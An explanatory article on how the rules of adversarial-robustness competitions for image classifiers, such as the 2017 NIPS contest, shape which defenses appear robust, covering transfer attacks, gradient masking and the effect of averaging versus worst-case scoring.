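# How competition formats determine which adversarial defenses appear robust

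## What a robustness competition measures

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Almost all image classifiers are vulnerable to such inputs, and researchers have proposed many defenses, which are models, or models with added components, that their designers claim are resistant. Since 2017, public contests have ranked defenses by running attacks against them. A defense's rank depends on both the defense and the contest's rules, because the rules determine which attacks it faces.

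The usual illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every pixel by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record and too small for a viewer to notice. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, labelled the original a panda and the altered copy a gibbon.

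Finding the right change took one calculation. A classifier has a loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would make the answer worse. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

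Here x is the image, y its correct label, f the classifier and L the loss. The method works because the small changes add up. If a model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds the results, this perturbation shifts the total by ε·m·n, and n is very large for a photograph.

The perturbation limit, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. Contests and benchmarks for photographs have mostly set it between 4/255 and 16/255 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Some instead limit the overall distance between the original and altered images.

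### Worst-case accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly. Worst-case accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker has picked the most damaging change the limit allows:

$$W(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) = y\}\Big]$$

In the formula, **1**{…} equals 1 if the model labels the changed image correctly and 0 otherwise. The minimum is taken over every allowed change δ, so an image scores 0 if any allowed change makes the model mislabel it. The expectation 𝔼 averages these scores over images.

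Nobody can compute this number for a model of useful size. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values. With a limit of 8/255, each value can take up to 17 settings, so the number of allowed images runs to roughly 3,780 digits. No shortcut is known, and the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*. Random sampling, the usual way to estimate ordinary accuracy, does not help either. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it at once.

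The alternative is to bound robustness from above and below. A mathematical proof that no allowed change fools a model on certain images gives a lower bound, but such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks, and the bound is often far too low. Attacks give an upper bound, because the model is certainly not robust on any image where an attack succeeds, but a better attack might succeed on some of the remaining images.

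Most published upper bounds come from the people who built the defense, which is a bad arrangement because they have to try hard to break something they have just spent months making work. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that most proposed defenses soon turned out to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, gave the same reason for holding the first big contest, at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017. In a contest, independent teams build the attacks and have an incentive to win. The organisers considered this a much better simulation of real security conditions than a test by the defense's developers, but less conclusive than a proof.

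### The gap between score and worst case

A contest gets around the impossible minimum by substituting a finite attack pool, the set of attacks that the organisers actually run against a defense. Call the pool A, and let a(x) be the altered image that attack a produces from x. The strictest score one can build from the pool counts an image as correct only if the defense survives every attack on it:

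$$S(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\{f(a(x)) = y\}\Big] \;\ge\; W(f)$$

The inequality holds because every a(x) is one of the allowed images, and the minimum over some of them can't be lower than the minimum over all of them. Many contests use a more lenient scoring rule, such as an average over attacks, which can only raise the score. So if the attacks respect the limit and a defense always gives the same answer for the same image, its score is at least its worst-case accuracy on the same set of images.

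The gap is the difference S(f) − W(f). Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define the same quantity in terms of loss and call it a model's obscurity to a given adversary. They point out that in ordinary machine learning the score on a test set is an unbiased estimate, so errors shrink as the test set grows, whereas the gap has a fixed direction and doesn't shrink. An organiser who doubles the number of test images therefore estimates S(f) more precisely but gets no closer to W(f).

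(The gap also takes the perturbation limit for granted. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) treats the limit as a separate source of error, since the images within ε of the original are only some of the adversarial examples one might care about. It illustrates this with a two-class model that looks perfectly robust inside the limit and has no robustness at all on the wider set. No choice of attack pool repairs that.)

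The rules of a contest can distort its scores in two ways. A level effect raises every defense's score by a similar amount, while a rank effect raises some defenses' scores more than others.

Suppose defense P has a worst-case accuracy of 40% and defense Q has 0%, meaning that for every image, some allowed change fools Q. A contest with a pure level effect of ten points would report 50% for P and 10% for Q. Both numbers are too high, but P still wins, so someone choosing between the two would choose correctly. Now suppose the attacks in the pool happen to be bad at finding Q's weaknesses, and the contest reports 50% for P and 90% for Q. The reported accuracy exceeds the worst case by 10 points for P and by 90 for Q. Q therefore wins by 40 points, even though it offers no protection against a competent attacker.

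Unequal gaps reverse the order only when Q's gap exceeds P's by more than P's true lead. Here, Q's gap is 80 points larger and P's true lead is 40. The scoreboard doesn't show worst-case accuracy, so nobody can use it to check whether the order has flipped. A defense could score 90% because it is excellent or because the attacks were poor.

### The choices that make up a format

Five choices settle which attacks enter the pool and how their results turn into a score.

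- What the attacker sees of the defense: everything, only its answers, or nothing.
- The order of moves. If the defense comes first, an attacker can respond to it. If the attacks come first, the defender can prepare for them.
- Whether an attack may change. A fixed attack is one that its author chose before knowing the defense and left alone afterwards. An adaptive attacker studies the particular defense and alters the attack to suit it.
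- The budget of queries and computing time. In the contest that Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, proposed for the following year, an attack could send a model at most 1,000 inputs per image and had 900 seconds for a batch of ten images.
- The scoring rule, which combines many attacks on many images into one number.

An attacker with white-box access has the defense's code and weights and can compute its gradients, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with GoogLeNet. The standard white-box attack today, projected gradient descent, repeats their single step many times with a smaller step size, moving the image back within the perturbation limit whenever a step takes it outside.

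An attacker with query access can't look inside the defense but can send it inputs and use the answers. The attacker can estimate a gradient by changing all the pixels slightly at random, making the opposite change, comparing the two answers, and repeating until a useful direction emerges. This works best if the defense returns its confidence in each label. If it returns only the final label, as in the 2018 proposal, the attack is decision-based and needs many more queries.

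An attacker with neither kind of access has to rely on transfer, which means building adversarial examples on their own models and then applying them, without any queries, to the unseen defense. This can work because two models often make the same mistakes even if they differ in design and training data. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of adversarial examples that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. Attackers improve their chances by building an example that fools several of their own models at once.

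An attacker with more access can do everything an attacker with less access can, so in principle each restriction on access either raises defenses' scores or leaves them unchanged. Brendel and colleagues judged that defending against unspecific transfer attacks is much simpler than defending against attacks aimed at a particular model. If all defenses gained equally from a restriction, their ranking would stay the same and the restriction would do little harm.

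### Why some defenses gain more than others

Gradient masking is the main reason a defense can appear more robust than it is. It makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, an image might have a single pixel with brightness 0.48, which an attacker can change by at most 0.03. The classifier's confidence in the correct label falls smoothly as brightness rises and drops below one half at 0.50. The attacker follows the slope, raises the brightness to 0.51, and the image is misclassified. If the defender replaces the smooth confidence with a hard output of 1 below 0.50 and 0 above, the slope at 0.48 becomes exactly zero, and an attack that follows the gradient leaves the pixel unchanged. But the classifier still gets 0.51 wrong. It makes the same decision as before on every possible image, so its worst-case accuracy is the same.

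An attacker could still find 0.51 by querying at random, or by computing the slope on their own smooth model and transferring the result. If an attack with less access does better than a white-box attack, the white-box attack is malfunctioning. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports a clear instance in a defense called thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000). The encoding changes in steps, which breaks the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, described below, the defense kept 80% accuracy against the white-box attack in its original evaluation, but examples transferred from another model reduced that to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then replaced the steps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, without changing the model, and accuracy fell to 30%.

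Masking also occurs when a defense uses randomness, because each gradient then comes from a version of the model that the attacker won't face again. Long chains of computation can cause it too, by making gradients vanish or explode. Masking is often unintentional. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses presented at one 2018 conference as robust to white-box attacks and found that seven relied on masking of one of these kinds.

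Adversarial training works differently, and most other defenses are compared against it. The trainer repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current model and trains the model to label them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulate this as choosing the weights that minimise the loss under the perturbation that maximises it. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues, which used the one-step attack, reduced the error rate on one-step adversarial examples of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a model trained only on one-step attacks may learn to mask its gradients against them. Mądry and colleagues instead trained against projected gradient descent from random starting points, and theirs was one of the two defenses out of nine in which Athalye and colleagues found no masking.

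An evaluation can overstate one defense's robustness far more than another's. Uesato and colleagues compared two defenses on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. PixelDefend, which uses a model of natural images to clean up each input before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy against the strongest transfer attack its designers had considered. An adversarially trained network kept 47% against a white-box gradient attack. Uesato and colleagues then attacked both with a query method that needs no gradients. PixelDefend's accuracy fell to about 10%, while the adversarially trained network kept 51%, more than it had against the gradient attack. The query attack succeeded where the gradient attack had failed on only 0.2% of images for that network.

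The reversal is partly explained by the first two figures coming from different kinds of attack. Mądry and colleagues measured their own CIFAR-10 network both ways and got 46% under white-box attack and 64% under transfer attack, so restricting attackers to transfer raises an adversarially trained model's measured accuracy by roughly 18 points. It raised PixelDefend's by about 65. The comparison is rough because the transfer attacks were not identical, but on those numbers a transfer-only contest would have put PixelDefend first, 75% to 64%. Athalye and colleagues, working separately at about the same time, attacked PixelDefend with approximate gradients instead of queries and reduced its accuracy to 9%.

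## Contests in which attackers never see the defense

The 2017 NIPS contest, organised by Google Brain, allowed only transfer attacks. PixelDefend would have ranked first under this kind of rule. The contest's four highest-ranked defenses all altered the image before classifying it.

### The rules in 2017

Kurakin and colleagues divided the contest into three tracks. A non-targeted attack was a program that had to alter a photograph so that an unknown classifier gave it any wrong label. A targeted attack had to make the classifier give a specified label. A defense was a classifier. The final round, in October 2017, had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses. The organisers ran all the attacks first, then ran every defense on every resulting image.

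The organisers used 5,000 secret photographs for the final round, none of which had ever appeared in a public dataset, and released 1,000 others for development. The photographs fitted the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers, so teams could start from existing models.

The organisers split the photographs into batches of 100 and drew a perturbation limit for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Each attack received the limit along with the batch. If it changed a pixel by more than the limit, the organisers moved the pixel back within it. Each attack or defense had 500 seconds per batch. An attack that left any image unprocessed didn't count towards the defenses' scores. The winning defense earned 691,044 points for a score of 0.953, which implies 725,000 attempts, or 145 attacks on 5,000 images, so 11 of the 156 attacks seem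 not to have counted.

An attack could not test images on a defense or adapt after failing. But the rules hid only the submissions, and much of what went into them was public. The teams that placed first, second and fourth in the defense track all used pre-trained classifiers, several of which anyone could download, and the leading attackers used many of the same ones to build their attacks.

### How to build a transfer attack

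Researchers call the attacker's own model a surrogate because its gradients stand in for the defense's. The simplest transfer attack computes the one-step perturbation of Goodfellow and colleagues on a surrogate and submits the result. Taking many small steps instead makes the attack much stronger against the surrogate but weaker against other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues measured this in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), using the public classifier Inception v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table gives the share of images that each model misclassified under each attack. The models classified all of these images correctly before they were altered.

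| Attack built on Inception v3 | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| Ten small steps | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| Ten small steps with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

Dong and colleagues describe attacks that take many small steps as overfitting to the surrogate. Classifiers trained on the same photographs end up with similar boundaries between classes, which is why adversarial examples transfer between them. But each classifier also makes errors of its own in small regions near an image. A plain iterative attack follows the surrogate's gradient greedily and easily ends up in one of these regions. In their tests, the more steps the attack took, the less often its examples fooled other models.

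Their remedy was momentum, a standard technique from training neural networks, which adds up the gradients from all the steps so far and moves in the direction of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\varepsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

f is now the surrogate, x₀ is the original photograph, T is the number of steps and g is the running total, which starts at zero. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total to keep at each step. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts large and small gradients on the same scale. Since each of the T steps changes a pixel by ε/T, the total change can't exceed the limit ε.

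Suppose that the scaled gradient for one pixel alternates between +3 and −1, in arbitrary units. A plain iterative attack uses only the sign of the current gradient, so it moves the pixel up and down in turn, and after ten steps the pixel is back where it started. With μ = 1, a momentum attack uses the sign of the running total, which goes 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6 and so on. The total stays positive, so the pixel moves up ten times and reaches the limit. The perturbation then reflects the general slope around the image, which other models are more likely to share.

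Dong and colleagues attacked several surrogates at once by averaging the models' logits, the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities, and attacking the average as if it were a single model. When they attacked the other three ordinary models in the table this way, with momentum, the examples fooled Inception v3 87.9% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the best single surrogate. Averaging the probabilities or the losses worked less well (83.3% and 81.9%).

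The team combined eight models for the contest. Four had ordinary training: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet (with 152 layers according to their paper, 101 according to the contest report). The other four had adversarial training, and three of those used a variant called ensemble adversarial training, which also trains on perturbations made on other, fixed models. Seven models had equal weight, and the eighth had a quarter as much. The attack ran for ten steps with μ = 1. It took a median of 423 seconds per batch, which left little room for more models.

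This attack won both attack tracks, with a different version for targeted attacks. The non-targeted version fooled the defenses 78.2% of the time on average. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both tracks, also attacked an ensemble, and the non-targeted version applied small random distortions to the image while computing the gradients. Because the attack programs received only images, without true labels, Huang used a classifier's prediction as the label.

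Targeted attacks transfer far worse than untargeted ones. The third-place team on the targeted track found that examples built on a single model almost never made a different model give the chosen label, and even the winner succeeded only 40.2% of the time. Targeted attacks made up 65 of the 156 attacks that the defenses faced. They were a gentler test, though any wrong label they caused still lowered a defense's score.

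Attacks worked much better on models in the attacker's ensemble than on models outside it. Dong and colleagues attacked six models together and fooled the combined ensemble on more than 99% of images, but they fooled an adversarially trained model left out of the ensemble on only 23% to 40%. A public model submitted unchanged was probably in the attackers' ensemble. A defender could avoid this by training a model that was hard to fool, or just by making the downloaded model behave differently enough from the attackers' copies.

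### The winning denoiser

The Tsinghua University team that won the attack tracks also won the defense track. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes the winning defense, in which a neural network estimates the perturbation in an altered image and subtracts it before the classifier labels the image.

Liao and colleagues first trained the denoiser to make the cleaned image x̂ match the original x pixel by pixel. On adversarial examples crafted against the classifier with perturbations of at most 16/255, this cut the average pixel error from 0.044 to 0.016, but the classifier's accuracy went from 14.4% to 13.8%. They compared the classifier's activations for original and cleaned images, layer by layer. The small perturbation that remained after cleaning grew from one layer to the next, and at the top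 layer it was almost as large as without cleaning.

So they changed the loss to measure the difference where it mattered:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

Here f_l(x) is the classifier's activation at layer l, close to the output. The contest version used the last convolutional layer, which summarises the features the classifier has detected. On the same examples, the denoiser raised accuracy to 67.4%, compared with 58.0% for a classifier with ensemble adversarial training. On unaltered images, it lowered accuracy only slightly, from 76.7% to 76.1%.

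The cleaned images were further from the originals, in pixel terms, than the adversarial images were. Liao and colleagues concluded that the network removes part of the perturbation and adds a pattern of its own that pushes the classifier back towards the right label. The name "denoiser" is therefore slightly misleading, since much of the defense is a learned counter-perturbation.

The winning team built a separate denoiser for each of four public classifiers, two of them adversarially trained, and averaged the classifiers' logits. They trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, most of them iterative attacks on ensembles and all with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The defense scored 95.3%, nearly three percentage points ahead of second place, and ran faster than the other leading entries.

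(That score also says something about the photographs. The classifier that Liao and colleagues used for development gets only 76.7% of *unaltered* ImageNet test images right, and averaging four models wouldn't close such a gap. The organisers had labelled the contest photographs by running an ImageNet classifier and checking its answers by hand, which probably favoured photographs that ordinary classifiers find easy. A defense that kept an ordinary classifier intact gave up very little on them.)

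A learned correction works if the perturbation resembles those in the training set, and in this contest it usually did. The team trained on iterative attacks against ensembles of public models, and the best attackers submitted the same kind of attack. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that how well the denoiser works depends on how representative the training attacks are.

The classifiers themselves were no more robust than before, because their weights stayed fixed while the denoiser trained. Any perturbation that got past the denoiser would work as well as ever. The denoiser is also a neural network, so an attacker with the weights of both networks could compute gradients through the two together, but contestants didn't have those weights. Even the "white-box" tests in the paper used examples built on the classifier alone, and Liao and colleagues note that the proper term for these is oblivious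 attacks. Kurakin and colleagues point out that defenses that clean the input had already failed against attackers who knew about them.

### The runner-up: random resizing

A team mostly from Johns Hopkins University took second place with a defense that needed no training. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels, enlarges it to a random size of up to 330, and places it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331. An existing classifier then labels the result. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position, and the program picks one at random each time.

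Randomly enlarging and padding an image disturbs a transferred perturbation because an iterative attack tunes each pixel of the perturbation to one network's response at one alignment. Enlarging blends neighbouring pixels and padding shifts the image, so the pattern no longer lines up with the network's filters. A dog in a photograph is still recognisable after the same changes. The random layers lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points on images that the networks classified correctly without them.

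Xie and colleagues tested the layers against attackers who didn't know about them. Two iterative attacks cut the accuracy of four networks to below 1% without the layers, but with them the networks classified 97% to 99% of the same images correctly. I would discount that recovery somewhat, because both attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

 

An attack that stops as soon as the image is barely across the boundary leaves it where almost any disturbance can push it back. One-step perturbations, which use the whole limit, survived the resizing much better. With a limit of 10/255, resizing raised Inception v3's accuracy from 33.0% to only 52.4%.

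The team therefore put the layers in front of an adversarially trained model, which already resisted one-step attacks. Their contest entry used the public Inception-ResNet with ensemble adversarial training, averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns, and mirrored the image half the time. The public model scored 77.3% and came 56th on its own, but scored 92.4% and came second with the random layers.

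The third- and fourth-place entries used similar ideas. Anil Thomas's entry (91.5%) applied JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming to the image. Yerkebulan Berdibekov's (91.2%) put a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a two-by-two window, in front of several adversarially trained networks. In Berdibekov's tests, described in the contest report, the filter made little difference to ordinary networks, but the filtered ensemble held up even against examples built on the same adversarially trained networks without the filter. Without the filter, the strongest of these examples fooled the individual networks 94% to 100% of the time.

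A two-by-two filter can't have removed the weaknesses of those networks, and neither can random resizing, which leaves every weight unchanged. The network still has adversarial examples for each of the 12,528 patterns, and an attacker needs a perturbation that works for most of the patterns at once. Xie and colleagues thought it computationally impossible to attack all of them together, but an attacker can use a random sample of the patterns if the sample is representative of the rest.

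### What later transfer attacks did to the top three

A year later, the five members of the runner-up team and two colleagues turned the team's defense into an attack in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They kept the winning attack's eight surrogates and its momentum. Their only change was to randomly resize and pad the image, with a probability of 40% at each step, before computing the gradient, so the perturbation had to keep working when the image moved.

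They reproduced the top three defenses and tested the new attack on 5,000 images under the contest's mixture of limits. The attack still had no queries and no access to the defenses' weights. The table gives its success rates alongside those of ghost networks, another method, which Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) tested on the same three defenses in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*.

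| Attack | Denoiser (1st) | Random resizing (2nd) | Anil Thomas (3rd) | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning attack, official contest result | 13.6% | 43.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| Winning attack, rerun by Xie and colleagues | 14.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 35.7% |
| Input diversity without momentum | 22.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| Input diversity with momentum | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% | 51.4% |
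| Winning attack with ghost networks | 14.8% | 52.3% | 51.7% | 39.6% |

Xie and colleagues report that their new attack raised the average success rate from 66.4% to 73.0%, which understates its improvement against unseen defenses. The average covers six models, three of which are public baselines in the attacker's own ensemble. The old attack already fooled those three more than 95% of the time, and the new one did slightly worse on them. On the three defenses the attacker hadn't seen, the average success rate rose by almost 16 points.

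The gains also changed the order of the defenses. Random resizing had finished second in the contest, just ahead of Anil Thomas's defense, and had held up marginally better against the winning attack. Against input diversity with momentum, it did worse than Thomas's defense by more than five points, because the attackers had practised on the transformation it relied on. This is only one attack, whereas the contest scored defenses on the whole pool, but it shows that a ranking can change without attackers getting more access.

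The attack had little effect on the denoiser, which applies a different kind of transformation from the one used to craft the attack. Four out of five adversarial examples still failed against it.

Ghost networks give an attacker a large ensemble without the computation needed to train many models. Li and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of each trained model by randomly switching off some of its units or rescaling the connections that skip over its layers. The attack uses a different copy at each step, so the extra copies don't make it slower. In one of their experiments, attacks had an average success rate of 52.5% with thirty copies of a single network as surrogates, compared with 46.8% with three separately trained networks.

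Li and colleagues compared their results with the official contest figures, which makes their gains on the contest defenses harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues found in their rerun that the same attack can score one to three points higher just because the organisers' random choice of limits differs. The 1.2-point gain against the denoiser is within that range. The gains of eight to nine points against the other two defenses are probably real, if a little smaller than they look.

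The third method came from asking why defenses resist transferred examples. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, mapped which parts of an image drive each model's decision. Ordinary classifiers rely on largely the same regions, but the defenses rely on different ones, either because they were trained on different data or because they transform the image first. A perturbation that fits the regions used by the surrogate therefore misses those used by the defense.

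To make the perturbation less specific, they optimised it over many copies of the image, each shifted by up to 10 pixels in each direction. With the maximum shift that would mean 441 gradients per step. But a convolutional network responds almost identically to a slightly shifted image, so a single gradient, blurred with a fixed kernel W, gives nearly the same result:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

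The asterisk stands for convolution, which here replaces each value of the gradient with a weighted average of its neighbours. An iterative attack can apply the same blurring at each step, with or without momentum and input diversity.

Their best attack fooled eight defenses 82% of the time on average, using transfer alone. The eight included the denoiser and adversarially trained public networks, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the table above. The result is still striking because researchers had selected these defenses for their apparent resistance to transfer. Blurring may also help especially against denoisers, since it produces smoother perturbations than those Liao and colleagues used to train theirs, but this is conjecture.

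Unlike the contestants of 2017, Dong and colleagues could study how the published defenses behaved before designing their attack. Xie and colleagues had inside knowledge of the runner-up's defense.

### Transfer attacks on current robust models

These figures are all dated. The networks are from the mid-2010s, and adversarial training on ImageNet at the time used only one-step attacks, as Liao and colleagues note. None of the top four defenses included a large classifier trained against strong iterative attacks, which is what "robust image model" usually means today.

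Transfer attacks do much worse against stronger defenses. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, 2024) argues that researchers had mostly tested new transfer and query attacks on weak defenses, and it tests 13 of the best-known ones on stronger models, such as those on the RobustBench leaderboard. Even the most advanced attacks struggled against simple adversarially trained models. Models built to withstand strong white-box attacks also resisted black-box attacks better than other models did.

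A transfer-only contest among such models alone would therefore probably change their scores more than their ranking. The format has a serious effect on the ranking when the field also includes defenses that only disrupt transferred perturbations.

The choice of surrogate matters more than it seemed to in 2017. Djilani found that transfer succeeds more often when the surrogate's robustness is similar to the target's. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They found that perturbations made on adversarially trained models transfer better than those made on ordinary ones. The winning attack of 2017 already included four adversarially trained models in its ensemble. Anyone who publishes a robust model therefore also gives attackers a better surrogate,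 and Awad and colleagues propose that evaluations measure both a model's own robustness and how well adversarial examples built on it transfer to other models.

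## Averaging over attacks or counting the worst one

The denoiser that won the 2017 defense track scored 95.3%, averaged over 145 attacks. One of those attacks cut its accuracy to 11.8%, but it still finished nearly three points ahead of the second-place defense. Ranking the same defenses by their accuracy against only the most damaging attack would have produced a very different order.

### Three scoring rules

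Let A be the attack pool, |A| the number of attacks in it and N the number of images. Attack a turns image x_k into a(x_k), and y_k is the correct label. The simplest rule gives every attempt equal weight:

$$S_{\text{avg}}(f) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(a(x_k)) = y_k\}$$

Kurakin and colleagues used this average for the official ranking in 2017. It equals the chance that the defense correctly classifies a randomly chosen image under a randomly chosen attack.

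After the contest they also computed each defense's accuracy against every attack separately and kept the lowest figure, the worst-attack score:

$$S_{\text{worst}}(f) = \min_{a \in A}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(a(x_k)) = y_k\}$$

The successor contest, the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) 2018, used a stricter rule. An image counted as correct only if the defense correctly labelled every altered version of it, from every attack. The winners of its defense track called this "all-or-nothing":

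$$S_{\text{all}}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\; \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\{f(a(x_k)) = y_k\}$$

All-or-nothing scoring is the strict score S(f) from earlier. It differs from the worst-attack score only in that it takes the minimum over attacks for each image before averaging over images, rather than after. The worst-attack score therefore assumes an attacker who picks one attack and uses it on every image, while all-or-nothing scoring lets the attacker use a different attack on each image.

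Suppose one attack fools a defense on images 1 to 50 of a 100-image test set, and another fools it on images 51 to 100. The defense's average and worst-attack scores are both 50%. But every image has an attack that fools the defense, so its all-or-nothing score is 0%. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes an addition to a library of attack code, extends the example to n attacks that each fool the defense on a different 1/n of the images. With ten such attacks, the average and worst-attack scores are both 90%, and the all-or-nothing score is still 0%.

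For any pool of attacks, the all-or-nothing score is at most the worst-attack score, which is at most the average. Adding an attack never raises the two stricter scores, and any drop brings them closer to worst-case accuracy. The average, however, rises whenever the new attack is weaker than the existing ones are on average, which moves it further from worst-case accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring image by image, although they note that the worst single attack often gives nearly the same figure in practice. The two figures should be close when one attack in the pool is better than the others on nearly every image. They are less likely to be close when the pool contains different kinds of attacks that fail on different images.

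### The 2017 ranking by worst attack

The contest report gives both scores for the top five defenses, for the organisers' best baseline, and for the entry with the highest worst-attack score of all 107. Sorted by worst-attack score, they come out like this:

| Defense | Worst-attack score | Average over all attacks | Official rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael Moraes | 53.6% | 87.2% | 24 |
| Yerkebulan Berdibekov (median filter) | 29.2% | 91.2% | 4 |
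| Anil Thomas (compression, rotation, zoom) | 26.7% | 91.5% | 3 |
| Random resizing | 25.2% | 92.4% | 2 |
| Denoiser | 11.8% | 95.3% | 1 |
| Stanford & Suns | 6.8% | 91.1% | 5 |
| Baseline (ensemble adversarial training) | 1.9% | 77.3% | 56 |

Scoring by the worst attack reverses the order of the top four. Moraes's entry was eight points behind the denoiser on average but classified more than four times as many images correctly against its worst attack. It took 17 seconds per batch, the same as the baseline, which suggests a single network with little added.

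The baseline scored 1.9% because the leading teams computed gradients on it directly. They could do this because Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues published the network after it won the first development round, as they report in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017).

The all-or-nothing ranking for 2017 is unknown. The published scores show only that the denoiser would score between 0% and 11.8%, and Moraes between 0% and 53.6%.

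### How an average dilutes a strong attack

Each of the 145 attacks altered 5,000 images, and the denoiser had 21,489 more correct answers in total than the runner-up. Even if four attacks had fooled it on every image, it would have lost at most 20,000 correct answers and still come first. Five such attacks would have put it behind the runner-up, since at its average of 4,766 correct answers per attack it would have lost about 23,800.

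Under the same arithmetic, Moraes got little credit for consistency. His entry never fell below 53.6%, so on the attack that hurt the denoiser most, it led by at least 41.7 points. That attack was one of 145, so those 41.7 points narrowed the denoiser's lead on the overall average by only 0.29 points.

Most of the pool was much weaker than that attack. The organisers' baseline, a one-step attack, ranked 44th of the 91 non-targeted entries. About half of the non-targeted attacks therefore did worse than a single gradient step, a method from 2014. The 65 targeted attacks were weaker still. An attack that fools almost no defenses adds a nearly perfect result to every defense's average.

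Weak attacks can change the ranking of defenses because they favor accuracy on images that are hardly altered, which helps some defenses more than others. Measurements in *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) show how this can change the winner. The team entered the 2018 contest and tested the 2017 denoiser alongside its own defense on the 1,000 development images. Its defense kept only the two most significant bits of each pixel value, added random noise, and passed the result to five adversarially trained networks. The table gives the accuracy of both defenses.

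| Attack | 2017 denoiser | Sharma and colleagues' defense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 85.1% |
| One step, one surrogate | 81.4% | 63.1% |
| Momentum attack, eight surrogates | 30.1% | 44.2% |
| Trained generator network | 0.0% | 42.0% |

Averaged over the three attacks, the denoiser scores 37.2% and the rival 49.8%. Adding three more copies of the one-step attack to the pool raises the denoiser's average to 59.3% and the rival's to 56.4%, so the denoiser wins, although the copies add no information about either defense. The worst-attack scores stay at 0% for the denoiser and 42.0% for the rival. Identical copies can't change an all-or-nothing score either.

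More generally, suppose a share w of the pool is too weak to fool any defense. A designer can give up c points of accuracy on unaltered images in exchange for h points against the strong attacks. On average, this pays only if

$$(1-w)\,h > w\,c$$

If two thirds of the attacks are weak, the designer needs to gain more than two points against strong attacks for every point given up on weak ones to raise the average. In one pair of otherwise similar 152-layer networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 78.9% to 62.3%, so it would have to gain more than 33 points against the strong attacks to break even. An average over mostly weak attacks therefore favours a defense like the denoiser, which repairs the input and leaves an accurate classifier unchanged.

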